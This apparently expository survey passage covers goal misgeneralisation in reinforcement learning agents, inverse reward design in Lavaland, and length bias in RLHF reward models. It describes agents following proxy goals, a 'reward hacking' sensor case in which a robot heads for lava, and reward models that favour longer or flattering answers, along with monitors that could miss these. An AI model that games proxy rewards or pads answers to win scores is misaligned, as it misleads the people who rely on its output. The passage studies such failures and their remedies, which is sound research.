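In one maze, the agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start and then walks to one of two goals. It receives +1 for reaching the goal of the matching colour, −1 for reaching the other, and −0.1 for each step. A trained agent always takes one route after a green signal and a different route after a purple one. Its location then reveals which signal it saw, so it can forget the colour without losing any reward.

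To define the problem, Suau and colleagues write Φ(s) for the part of the state s that the agent keeps, which here is its location. The policy π confounds Φ if, for some state and action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the corresponding probabilities of the next state differ. The left side is the reward when the agent gets there by following its own policy. On the right, "do" marks an intervention on the location, which leaves everything the agent has forgotten free to vary. An agent that walks to the green goal by its usual route earns +1. An agent placed there by hand earns +1 or −1, depending on the signal, which averages 0 if both colours are equally likely.

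Suau and colleagues tested this by adding ice that made the agent slip from one route to the other. Agents trained with PPO did worse on the ice as their behavior became more habitual. DQN, which learns from stored experience, kept performing well when it stored 100,000 past steps. With only 10,000, the stored steps came from recent, similar policies, and performance on the ice declined. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones prevented the decline in this maze, but random actions were not enough in a task where the agent had to fetch a key before opening a door.

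Suau and colleagues ran no monitors, but the example shows how one could miss the problem even while reading the right variables. After a slip, the agent is in a familiar place and the signal was a familiar colour, but the combination is new. A monitor could detect this by checking location and signal together, but not by checking them separately. A monitor restricted to what the policy uses would check only the location.

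Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, finds a partial remedy in the advantage, a quantity that many algorithms already use. It is the return from an action in a particular state, minus the average return across the states that look the same to the agent. Suau proves that its size is proportional to

1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))

where P is how often that state and action occur among the situations the agent treats as the same. Suppose the agent has the key in 99% of its visits to some location and always moves right when it does. This routine case is then multiplied by 0.01 and so has little effect on training, while a rare visit without the key has much more. In three simple environments, agents trained with advantages coped with unfamiliar routes, while agents trained on unadjusted returns did not. PPO normally uses advantages too, yet it still failed on the ice. Suau reports that details such as the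 batch size, the amount of experience used in each update, can significantly affect what an agent learns.

### Two later remedies

In 2023, Armstrong and colleagues tried to recover the right goal without any reward from the new levels. Their proprietary method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), collected images from 50 levels with misplaced coins and compared them with rewarded and unrewarded images from training. It produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. An agent trained on the average of the two got the coin in 65.42% of test levels. When a person looked at one example image for each candidate and picked the right one, the figure rose to 71.70%. That choice supplied one bit of information about the intended reward that the training levels could not provide. Although the paper is subtitled "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation",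 the final agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) change which levels the agent trains on. They call a level "distinguishing" if pursuing the wrong goal can reduce the agent's reward, as when the coin is in the middle. Suppose only 1% of training levels are distinguishing and the return on each level lies between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly then loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops when the average return is within 0.01 of the best possible may therefore produce that agent (Theorem 1).

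Their alternative uses regret, the gap between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent gets. An adversary picks the levels where regret is highest, and training reduces regret on those levels. If the agent ignores the coin, the adversary can keep choosing levels with misplaced coins, even if such levels were originally rare. In the basic version of the theory, the policy sees the whole level, so a perfect policy has zero regret everywhere. Any policy whose worst-case regret is at most ε is therefore within ε of the best possible return on every mixture of levels, including the mixture it encounters in deployment (Theorem 2).

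Real training only approximates this adversary. In a maze where a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the corner, ordinary training on randomly drawn levels failed until about 10% of levels were distinguishing, so the 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not a general rule. All the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded with even fewer. The strongest method, which used the exact best return for each level, was robust in all three test environments even when only 1 in 100,000 levels was distinguishing.

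That exact figure is rarely available, so a practical method has to estimate it, for example from the highest return the agent has achieved on the level. In a task where the agent collects keys to open chests, it rarely achieved a high return by chance when chests were scarce, so the estimates were unreliable and one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training. If the original levels include no distinguishing ones, the adversary also has to be able to create new kinds of level to find any.

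The approach also requires the reward to be correct in the rare levels that the adversary selects. The cheese maze meets this condition because its code gives +1 for reaching the cheese wherever it is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues caution that in practice a reward may be wrong in these unusual cases, and the adversary could then concentrate training on the levels where the reward is least reliable.

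## Lavaland: treating the written reward as evidence of the goal

Training on rare levels helps only if the reward is correct in them. The reward Alice wrote for her grass-avoiding robot scores lava arbitrarily, so more training on maps with lava would teach the robot to follow that score.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the designer's written reward as evidence of what she wants. That evidence applies to the maps she had in mind and may mean little on others. They call inferring the intended reward from the written one inverse reward design (IRD). IRD is the main proposal for monitoring the designer's goal, because it replaces a goal nobody can observe with a list of candidate goals and their probabilities.

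### From the written reward to the intended one

IRD assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if the behaviour it produces in the training environment is good by her true goal. It assumes nothing about behaviour in other environments. This assumption is about the behaviour a proxy produces, whereas other work defines a proxy by its correlation with the goal.

To make the assumption precise, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe each route ξ (xi) by a list of features φ(ξ) (phi), such as the number of grass cells on it. A reward is a list of weights w, one for each feature, and the reward for a route is the weighted sum w·φ(ξ). Let w̃ be the weights Alice wrote, w* the weights that would express what she wants, and M̃ the training environment. Let φ̃ be the average features of the routes that a robot optimising w̃ takes in M̃. The value of those routes to Alice is then w*·φ̃,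 and the probability that she writes w̃ is

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and β (beta) measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. If β is 0, she picks a reward at random, and if it is very large, she almost always picks one of the best.

Bayes' rule turns this around to give the probability that some candidate w is the intended reward:

P(w* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

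P(w) is the prior, the probability of the candidate before seeing Alice's reward. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ̃′) over all the rewards Alice could have written, where φ̃′ is the average features each reward would have produced. Without dividing by Z(w), a candidate that gave every route a high value would look probable whatever Alice wrote.

An invented example shows why the training environment matters. Alice can write a reward that ignores lava or one that penalises it, and she chooses the first. The robot starts with two equally probable hypotheses, that lava is harmless and that crossing it loses Alice 3 points. Suppose the training map has lava on the shortest route, going around it loses 1 point, and β is 1.

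| | If lava is harmless | If lava costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Value to Alice of the reward that ignores lava | 0 | −3 |
| Value to Alice of the reward that penalises lava | −1 | −1 |
| Probability that she writes the one that ignores lava | 73% | 12% |

Alice's choice of reward is therefore evidence that lava is harmless, and the probability that it carries a 3-point penalty falls from 50% to 14%. If the training map has no lava, both rewards produce the same route, so Alice is equally likely to write either one whether or not lava is harmful, and the probability stays at 50%.

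Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this reasoning to how people understand "some of the apples are red". Listeners usually conclude that some are not red, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. Similarly, Alice's failure to mention lava is informative only if she had a reason to mention it.

In larger problems, Z(w) is very hard to calculate because it requires finding the best route for every reward Alice might have written. One approximation uses a random sample of those rewards. The other uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour. The robot works out how it would behave in training under Alice's reward, then infers her goal as if a person had demonstrated that behaviour β times.

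### Planning for the worst candidate

The robot still has to choose a route. It could pick the route with the highest average value across the candidates, but for weighted sums this is the same as planning with a single reward that uses the average weights. The uncertainty would then have no effect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of candidates w₁, w₂, … from the posterior, the probabilities given by the second formula, and choose the route that maximises

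Σₜ minᵢ wᵢ·φ(sₜ)

where sₜ is the cell the robot occupies at step t. For each cell, the robot takes the lowest value that any sampled candidate assigns to it, and then adds up these values along the route.

They also tried using a single worst candidate for the whole route, but this was substantially less robust. They suspect the cause is the sample of candidates. When each cell can have its own worst candidate, the sample needs only one that gives lava a low reward, but a single candidate for the whole route must give a low reward to every kind of terrain at once.

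Worst-case planning also depends on where the reward scale has its zero. Suppose the robot is choosing between two routes, and we redefine the features so that the second route scores 0 on all of them. That route is then worth 0 under every candidate reward, so the robot will choose the first only if every candidate scores it above 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three ways to set the zero. If it is set at the start cell, the robot tends to stay put when it is very uncertain. Setting it at the average features from training worked best, and makes the robot fall back on routes that resemble those in training.

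### Two sensors that stop agreeing

One version of the experiment gives the robot two sensors that agree in training and disagree about lava. A simplified version is easy to work through by hand. Let sensors A and B each report 1 for a target and 0 for anything else, so that the reward for a cell is

w_A × (reading of A) + w_B × (reading of B)

In training the two sensors' readings are always equal, so the reward for a target is w_A + w_B. Every route therefore has the same total reading for A as for B, and both exp(β w·φ̃) and Z(w) depend only on the sum of the two weights. Because the weights (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) all add up to 1, Alice's reward provides no evidence for choosing between them, and their probabilities relative to one another stay the same as in the prior.

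Suppose Alice wrote the reward (0, 1), which uses only sensor B. The test map contains a lava cell that sensor A reads as grass and sensor B reads as a target. The robot starts 2 steps from the lava cell and 8 steps from the real target. Each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward, and the run ends when the robot reaches either one.

| Candidate weights (A, B) | Total for going to the lava cell | Total for going to the real target |
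|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| (0, 1), as written | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A robot that takes Alice's reward literally goes to the lava. So does a robot that averages over three equally probable candidates, because the lava's average value is 0.3 and the real target's is 0.2. A robot that plans for the worst case goes to the real target, because the lava's lowest value is −0.2, while the target's value is 0.2 however the weight is divided.

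None of the three candidates gives lava a negative value, so the robot avoids the cell only because it might be worth nothing. A broader prior would include weights such as (2, −1), which also add up to 1 and make the lava cell worth −1 before step penalties. How strongly the robot avoids the cell therefore depends on the prior, and the training environment contains no evidence that could correct that prior.

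A monitor on sensor B, the only variable this reward reads, would have missed the lava, because the sensor reports a target there just as it did at every target in training. Monitoring sensor A separately wouldn't help, because it reports grass, which was common in training. Only the combination is new, so a monitor would have to check both readings together. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues didn't test any of these monitors, but these conclusions follow from the set-up.

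Checking the two readings together may be enough to detect lava, but IRD can also help the robot recognise when a new combination doesn't matter. Suppose the robot also records the colour of each cell, and in training Alice could have steered it towards blue cells but gave colour no weight. Candidates that give colour a large weight then become less probable, because a designer who cared about colour would probably have used that weight. An unusual combination of colour and terrain would hardly affect the robot's plans, although it might trigger a monitor that checks only for novelty. But if every cell in training was the same colour, Alice's reward provides no evidence about whether colour matters, and a robot with a broad prior would avoid a harmless new colour for the same reason it avoids lava.

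### Four versions of the experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD on randomly generated maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, apart from the target. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass, so the ratio of dirt to grass stayed the same.

| Version | What the robot observes | How lava appears |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | A separate indicator for grass, dirt, target and lava | As an indicator that was always off in training |
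| Reward hacking | Indicators for grass, dirt and target from each of two sensors | As grass to one sensor and a target to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers for each cell | As numbers from a different distribution |
| Classifier features | The same 50 numbers, which a classifier turns into grass, dirt or target | As one of those three labels |

In the first two versions, the proxy's weights were random. In the other two, the proxy was meant to give +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. For raw observations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sampled 1,000 examples of the three terrains and fitted a weighted sum of the 50 numbers to those values. For classifier features, they assigned the values to the classifier's labels. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

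In both versions, robots given indicators entered lava less often when they used IRD than when they took the proxy literally. The results with raw observations were similar, even though nobody had defined a feature for lava. Many weightings of the 50 numbers explain Alice's reward about equally well in training, and some penalise lava, so a planner that assumes the worst case will avoid it.

All the methods did worse with classifier features. The literal robot did worse because a single lava cell that looks like a target is enough to mislead it. In an invented example with five lava cells, if the classifier gives each cell one of three equally likely labels at random, the chance that at least one is labelled as a target is about 87%. IRD did worse because the robot's training behaviour depended on the labels, while the candidate rewards were weighted sums of the raw numbers. IRD had to find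 weights that reproduced this behaviour and also estimate how uncertain those weights were.

This supports placing a monitor before the classifier rather than after it, although Lavaland had no shadows or wet leaves to cause false alarms. The indicator version also shows how monitoring only the reward's parents could leave out the most useful variable. If Alice gives the lava indicator a weight of zero, her reward doesn't depend on it, so it isn't a parent. A monitor of the other three indicators could still detect lava, but only by checking whether all three were off at once.

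In every version, the robot planned its route directly from a reward, without a separately trained policy. IRD addresses a reward that is wrong outside training. These experiments don't test whether it helps when the reward is right but the policy has learned to follow something else, as the CoinRun agent's policy did.

### A goal that nobody observes

*The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) explains that monitoring the goal is difficult because a system has no access to the true goal, so it can't detect the gap between that goal and the one its designer specified. Hadfield-Menell proposes building systems that respond to their own uncertainty about the goal.

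A monitor can measure that uncertainty. In the two-sensor example, the three candidates assign the lava cell values of 0, 0.5 and 1 before the step penalty, but all assign the real target a value of 1. An operator could set an alarm to go off when the candidates' values for the robot's planned route differ widely. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used these differences only to choose routes, so they did not measure how often such an alarm would be false or too late.

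The alarm can also fail to go off if the list of candidates doesn't include the intended reward or something close to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of describing terrain by its red, green and blue values, since a weighted sum of colours is unlikely to represent what Alice wants. For a simpler case, suppose terrain is described only by its brightness, which is 1 for grass, 2 for dirt and 3 for lava, and every candidate reward is a straight line in brightness. Any line that gives dirt a higher reward than grass must give lava a higher reward than dirt. All the candidates that fit Alice's written reward would then give lava the highest reward, so the alarm wouldn't go off.

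More evidence doesn't necessarily solve this. Hadfield-Menell analyses a robot that follows a person's orders but can't represent some of the things the person cares about. However long it runs, there is still some chance it will take a worse action than it could have taken. One reviewer of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked what to do about the prior, while accepting that no answer would work for every problem. Another wanted to see the method applied to a real task, with a reward written by a person.

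IRD also requires the robot to know which training environment Alice had in mind. If the robot in the earlier example with two hypotheses wrongly assumes that the training map contained lava, it will treat Alice's failure to penalise lava as deliberate and lower the probability that lava is harmful to 14%, when it should stay at 50%. *Introduction to choice set misspecification in reward*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a classification of related errors, in which a robot is mistaken about the options a person was choosing between.

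IRD also assumes that Alice's mistakes are simple and unsystematic. Suppose the training maps do contain mud, but Alice never notices the robot driving through it. Her reward leaves out mud because she overlooked it, but IRD treats the omission as evidence that she doesn't mind mud. If she overlooks mud on every map, each new map strengthens the wrong conclusion. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that future work should allow for systematic errors and test the method on people.

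Even when all these assumptions hold, a robot that plans for the worst case avoids anything its designer's reward leaves uncertain, so it will avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will need to ask the designer follow-up questions.

### Asking the designer

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) turns reward design into a series of such questions. In its example, the designer of a flight-booking assistant starts with a penalty for price, sees the assistant choose a cheap flight with a layover, and adds a penalty for layovers. The assistant now picks the right flight in training, so she makes no further changes. She also dislikes overnight flights but never included that in the reward, and the assistant later books one.

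IRD can't recover this preference from the finished reward, which shows only which flight was best in training. In the active method, the designer chooses between two rewards that would both lead to inferior flights. One would lead to an $8 daytime flight and the other to a cheaper overnight flight. She prefers the first, so avoiding an overnight flight matters more to her than the saving.

Choices between inferior options can be very informative. Picking the best of five rewards allows only five answers, but comparing them in pairs can reveal their complete order, out of 120 possible orders. The method selects the question that is expected to reduce uncertainty about the intended reward the most (the greatest expected information gain). This favours questions whose answers are hard to predict now but would be easy to predict if the intended reward were known.

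Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on choosing among 100 flights and on navigating a grid with 20 objects that the agent should approach or avoid. After as few as five questions, small sets of rewards led to better results in new environments than full IRD, even when the questions were chosen at random. Choosing the questions by information gain improved the results further. However, the designers were simulated and made errors at exactly the rate the method assumed.

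The questions also can't reveal anything about a feature that is absent from the training environment. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't infer the weight of lava. If neither of two rewards would take the robot near lava, the designer's choice between them provides no evidence about lava's weight.

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, address this by having the robot propose new environments. The designer writes a reward for a few environments, and the robot uses it to update the probabilities of the candidate rewards. It then searches a large collection of simulated environments for the one where a revised reward would be most informative, and asks the designer for that revision. If the new environment contains something she hadn't considered, she can add a feature for it, and the method reinterprets all her earlier rewards using the longer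 list.

The test used a simulated car that has to merge into the left lane, with a reward made up of six features. With simulated designers, the proposed environments improved the car's behaviour in new traffic more quickly than random environments or those with the most closely packed traffic. Some of the useful environments looked easy, such as a road with only two other cars, where the current reward caused a crash.

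In a study with 14 robotics experts, the proposed environments also led to rewards with the fewest violations of seven criteria, such as collisions and driving off the road. In some of the environments that the experts rated highest as edge cases, the car violated none of the criteria, though in several it narrowly avoided a collision. An alarm based only on a list of forbidden outcomes would have missed these cases.

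The approach moves the problem of the unseen goal into development, when a designer can still see the behaviour and reject it. But He and Dragan write that their method works best when the development environments include every scenario the robot will meet in use, and they warn of unanticipated failures otherwise. If nobody thought to put lava in the simulator, the robot can't propose a map that contains it.

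### Inferring intent with a language model

A language model was trained on text about lava even if Alice never mentioned it, so it might supply some of the missing information. Two recent methods use language models to infer what a person wants, though both start from demonstrations rather than a written reward.

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write reward code that explains an expert's behaviour, and an evolutionary search to improve the code. It reports accurate rewards and strong trained policies on benchmarks that include simulated robots and Android devices. Because the reward is code, an engineer can read it to identify the reward's parents and monitor them, which isn't possible with a reward hidden in a neural network. But the search favours code that fits the demonstrations. Two programs that differ only in their treatment of lava would fit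 lava-free demonstrations equally well, so the choice between them would depend on the language model's assumptions.

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) addresses new objects directly. Suppose a person shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class. Later the robot finds modelling clay, a toothbrush and a dish scrubber. The scrubber looks like a paintbrush and the toothbrush has a similar name, but only the clay is an art supply. A learned reward that favours paintbrushes may give the clay an arbitrary score.

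GIFT handles this in three steps:

1. A language model compares the person's demonstrations with the robot's default movements and describes the intent behind the difference, such as packing art supplies.
2. The model matches each new object to a training object that plays the same role under that intent, or labels it a "distractor" if it is irrelevant.
3. The robot applies its original reward as if the training objects were present, so clay earns what a paintbrush would.

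Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four tabletop tasks with more than 50 new objects. They measured how often the reward correctly predicted which of two movements the person would prefer. GIFT beat the next best method by 20% on the two harder tasks and by 7% on the two easier ones. The other methods matched objects by appearance, by the similarity of their descriptions, or by asking the same language model without telling it the intent. On a physical robot arm, GIFT correctly favoured packing the clay and storing an iPhone with the valuables.

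They also derive a limit on the error that this matching can introduce. Let R be the learned reward, ξ′ a new sequence of states, and f(ξ′) the sequence after matching. Let Kₜ be the similarity between the original and matched states at step t under the inferred intent, from 0 to 1. If the reward changes by at most L times the loss of similarity, then

|R(f(ξ′)) − R(ξ′)| ≤ L × Σₜ (1 − Kₜ)

The limit is only narrowly reassuring because it compares the matched score with the score the learned reward would have given the new objects directly, a score that Amin and colleagues describe as potentially arbitrary. It doesn't compare either score with the intended reward. The similarity also depends on the inferred intent, so if the language model inferred that intent incorrectly, the limit could be very small while the robot does the wrong thing.

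GIFT would face a further difficulty in Lavaland, though nobody has tested it there. The language model could match lava to grass, dirt or the target, or label it a distractor. Grass is the sensible choice, since it is the only terrain Alice wanted to avoid, but the robot would then cross lava wherever it would cross grass. A newer model than the GPT-4o that Amin and colleagues used might choose matches more reliably, but it would still have no option for something worse than anything in training. GIFT also doesn't estimate its uncertainty or abstain when uncertainty is high. Amin and colleagues suggest adding such an estimate and asking the user further questions to refine the inferred intent.

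## Answer length in language-model reward models: a cause of the score but not of quality

Alice could write a reward for her robot, even though she left out lava. Nobody has a formula for scoring the helpfulness of answers to arbitrary questions, so developers of language models usually learn a reward from people's choices between answers. They train a reward model, a neural network that takes a question and an answer and returns a score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then learns to write answers that score highly.

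Reward models often give longer answers higher scores, even when the extra words add nothing useful. Length is a cause of the score but only a correlate of the quality the developer wanted, so advice to monitor "the causes of the reward" is ambiguous.

### How comparisons become a score

The training data are pairs of answers to the same question, with a label showing which one the annotator chose. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, describe the standard method. The developer takes a trained language model and adds a small final layer, which converts the model's internal summary of the question and answer into a score r. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, gives the probability that an annotator chooses answer A over answer B:

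P(A chosen over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Suppose annotators choose the longer answer in 70% of pairs, and the network has so far learned only to tell which answer is longer. It fits their choices best by scoring the longer answer about 0.85 points higher, since exp(0.85) / (exp(0.85) + 1) is about 0.70. The gap is the same whether annotators like length itself or the longer answers happened to contain more useful information. A real network also learns other features, but nothing in this training stops it from using length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures three other features of this kind: paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text.

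### Two meanings of "causal feature"

Length may or may not count as causal, depending on whether the target is the network's score or the quality of the answer. The same is true of the view of the board in the gridworld. Researchers who promise a reward model based on "causal features" usually mean features that cause quality, while an engineer who asks what the reward depends on means features that cause the score.

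An engineer can find the variables that a hand-written reward depends on by reading its code. A reward network takes every token (a word or piece of a word) in the question and answer as input, so its formal parents are all the tokens. Almost every new answer is a new sequence of tokens, so a monitor that flagged unfamiliar sequences would flag nearly everything. Length is not one of the formal parents, because it is a property of the tokens taken together. A useful monitor should track the network's effective parents, the properties of the text that change the score. To find them, someone has to edit the input and check whether the score changes.

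### Editing the input

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, ran early tests of this kind on images. In one gridworld, a goal block appears in one of two corners. The agent earns 1 for covering it and 0 otherwise. They trained a network to predict this reward from the images before and after each move. A saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel affects the output, suggested that the network relied almost entirely on the image after the move. But the environment's code uses both images, because it checks whether the agent now covers a block that was visible before the move.

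Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had learned to output 0 if a goal block is visible after the move and 1 otherwise. This shortcut works in training because the block disappears from view when the agent covers it. They tested the guess with handmade images.

| Hand-made situation | Correct reward | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| No goal block anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Agent covers one block, another is visible | 1 | Close to 0 |
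| Agent covers one block, many others are visible | 1 | Negative |

In effect, the network rewarded the absence of a visible goal block. Agents trained on this reward still did almost as well as agents trained on the correct one, even on boards with two goals. On those boards, reaching a block raised the output from slightly below 0 to about 0, which was enough to guide the agent. An alarm triggered by the changed outputs would have been false. But Michaud and colleagues point out that if the board contained an object that removed all the goal blocks, the same network would reward the agent for going to that object.

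A network trained on the game Seaquest relied mainly on the score display, which changes at the moment the player earns a point. In Breakout, where the display updates one step late, the network relied on the ball.

It is harder to change only the length of a text, because a longer answer may also contain more facts. *One Bias After Another* (2026) avoids this problem by using school maths problems, where an experimenter can shorten or pad a solution while keeping its final answer correct. An older reward model gave wordier solutions higher scores, but some newer models overcorrect and give them lower scores. The paper requires only that length make no difference to the score when correctness is fixed, so that wordiness alone can't push a wrong answer above a right one.

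### Three methods for separating quality from length

Yang and colleagues propose CausalRM, which splits the network's internal summary into two parts:

1. An encoder turns the summary into a "causal" list of 128 numbers and a "non-causal" list of 512.
2. The final layer computes the score from the causal list alone.
3. A second predictor tries to guess the annotator's choice from the non-causal list, and training changes the encoder to make those guesses fail.
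4. A decoder has to reconstruct the original summary from both lists, which discourages the encoder from discarding information.

Further penalties limit how much information each list can hold. Nobody marks length as spurious for the network. A feature counts as causal if it helps predict the label.

To test for length bias, Yang and colleagues grouped correct maths solutions by length and compared the groups' average scores. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.03 for CausalRM, and 0.12 and 0.09 for two methods that target length specifically. The ordinary reward model gave longer solutions lower scores, the reverse of the usual bias. However, this test compares solutions to different problems, and the longer solutions may be to harder problems.

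In their other test, a true intervention, they changed only the final answer of a solution. When they replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, CausalRM's score fell in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for the ordinary model. Even CausalRM therefore didn't lower the score in about one case in seven.

In CROME, the method of Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, a language model lists the attributes that cause an answer to a given question to be good, such as factuality or relevance. The language model then rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse, and the reward model learns to score the better version higher. CROME also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question. Neither answer is useful there, so CROME labels the pair a tie, and training pushes the two scores together. If one answer is twice as long as the other,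 the reward model learns not to score it higher for its length.

These ties matter because improving an answer often makes it longer. CROME's theoretical guarantee assumes that changing causal attributes doesn't change spurious ones. A rewrite that adds a missing fact breaks this assumption because it also adds length. Srivastava and colleagues recognise that length can change along with clarity, and they designed the unrelated questions partly to deal with this.

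Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, treat the intent behind the prompt as the causal variable. Their method, CARP, rests on the idea that an answer which addresses a question should contain enough information to reconstruct it:

1. Collect 20,000 prompts with four answers each, from different sources.
2. Train a decoder to predict a numerical representation of the prompt from each answer. All four answers have the same target, so the decoder should learn what they share and ignore differences in style.
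3. Measure the prediction error s for each answer. A low error means that the answer fits the prompt.
4. Train the reward model with these errors included in the Bradley–Terry formula.

In the last step, the usual score gap between the chosen and rejected answers, r_c − r_r, becomes

(r_c − r_r) + k(s_c − s_r)

where k sets the strength of the adjustment. If the chosen answer fits the prompt better, the second term is negative, so the network has to learn a larger score gap to explain the same choice. The result is equivalent to subtracting k × s from the ordinary reward.

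To test the decoder, Lu and colleagues had a language model rewrite chosen answers to be longer or more flattering. The decoder gave the original the lower error in 87.7% of cases. But when comparing chosen answers with rejected ones, it gave the chosen answer the lower error only 48.7% of the time, about the same as guessing. Lu and colleagues see this as a sign that the error adds information the labels don't contain. The result also means that the error alone can't show which answer people would choose. They caution that the decoder may favour an answer that is on topic but factually wrong.

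The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each reward model scored the better answer higher. RewardBench is a public test covering chat, safety and reasoning. RRM (robust reward model) is an earlier method that adds artificial comparisons to the training data to weaken the influence of features unrelated to the question.

| Method | Test | Ordinary model | RRM | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
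| CausalRM | Maths benchmarks not used in training | 83.0 | Not tested | 85.6 |
| CausalRM | Dialogue benchmarks not used in training | 59.7 | Not tested | 62.3 |
| CROME | RewardBench | 79.14 | 83.46 | 85.46 |
| CARP | RewardBench | 83.09 | 84.38 | 85.42 |

The RewardBench rows use the same 9-billion-parameter base model and weight the four categories equally. CROME and CARP reach almost the same score, and CROME's gain is larger mainly because its ordinary model scored lower. The training data differed, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better. Lu and colleagues' main result, a rise from 83.22% to 86.83%, gives more weight to categories with more pairs.

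The averages also obscure some lower scores. CROME did worse than RRM on the harder chat questions, at 65.83% compared with 69.15%, and CARP did slightly worse than the ordinary model on safety, at 88.24% compared with 89.73%. A good response to a harmful request is often a refusal, which doesn't do what the prompt asks. Lu and colleagues switch off the adjustment for extreme cases, but this only partly solves the problem.

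CARP reduced the effect of length. Lu and colleagues lengthened 100 helpful answers, then shortened the results without changing the content. A model unaffected by length should choose each version about half the time. CARP scored 48.0% on this test and the ordinary model 24.6%, so length affected the ordinary model, though the score alone doesn't show in which direction.

### What the labels are evidence of

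All three methods still learn from labels, which are only evidence of what the developer wants. The problem is clearest in CausalRM. If annotators consistently choose longer answers, length helps to predict their choices. Training therefore favors including length in the causal list, and step 3 pushes it out of the non-causal list, so this definition counts a bias shared by the annotators as a cause of quality.

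CausalRM's theory avoids this by assuming that the data come from several environments that share the mechanism behind the reward, as invariant causal prediction does. It also requires the causal list to have the same distribution in every environment, but no term in the training objective enforces this.

An experiment by Yang and colleagues shows that labels can make an irrelevant phrase look like a strong sign of quality. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones in the dialogue training data. A rule that picks the answer with the phrase, and guesses when both or neither have it, would be right 80% of the time. That is higher than CausalRM's 72.3% accuracy on unaltered test pairs from the same source.

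They then added the phrase at random to 30% of all test answers. The ordinary model was 11.4 points less accurate than when trained and tested on unaltered data, while CausalRM lost only 1.7 points. This robustness can't have come from the labels, which favoured the phrase. Removing the penalties or the second predictor made CausalRM less robust, so the limits on what each list can store probably help. It is less clear whether they would also help against a preference that annotators really have.

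Lu and colleagues, citing earlier studies, attribute length bias and flattery partly to human preferences. AI judges, which some developers use in place of human annotators, show a similar pattern. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), doubling the length of a medical answer was associated with a rank 1.31 places better. The comparison held the question and judge fixed and accounted for which model wrote the answer, but it couldn't rule out that the longer answers were better.

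Expert labels also depend on how they are collected. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising attorneys assess legal work that a language model had produced at three intended levels of quality. The attorneys' judgments matched the intended order about 67% of the time when they compared two documents directly, but 54% when they scored documents against a list of criteria. The intended order may not be right in every case, but the two procedures would train a reward model noticeably differently on the same work. The paper also warns that raters can agree with one another by relying on the same surface cues.

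Length can also be part of what people want, as when someone asks for exactly 100 words. Otherwise, its effect on quality depends on what the extra words contain. Adding the oven temperature to a bread recipe improves it, but adding a history of bread doesn't. *One Bias After Another* reports earlier findings that spurious correlation alone doesn't explain length bias well, and that attempts to remove the bias often overcorrect and hurt performance.

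Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, call a feature spurious if the expected true reward doesn't depend on it once we know the question and all the other features on our list. Length may therefore count as spurious if the list includes completeness, but it counts as relevant if completeness is missing, because length then stands in for it. They add that we can't fully determine from preference data alone which features are causes of the true reward.

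### What happens after a length penalty

Even when a developer is sure that answers are too long, penalising length can create a new problem. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model on the reward

score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

With λ = 4, the penalty subtracts 4 points for every extra 100 tokens. It made answers shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues explain that features such as length and confidence are correlated, and that suppressing one makes training push harder on the others.

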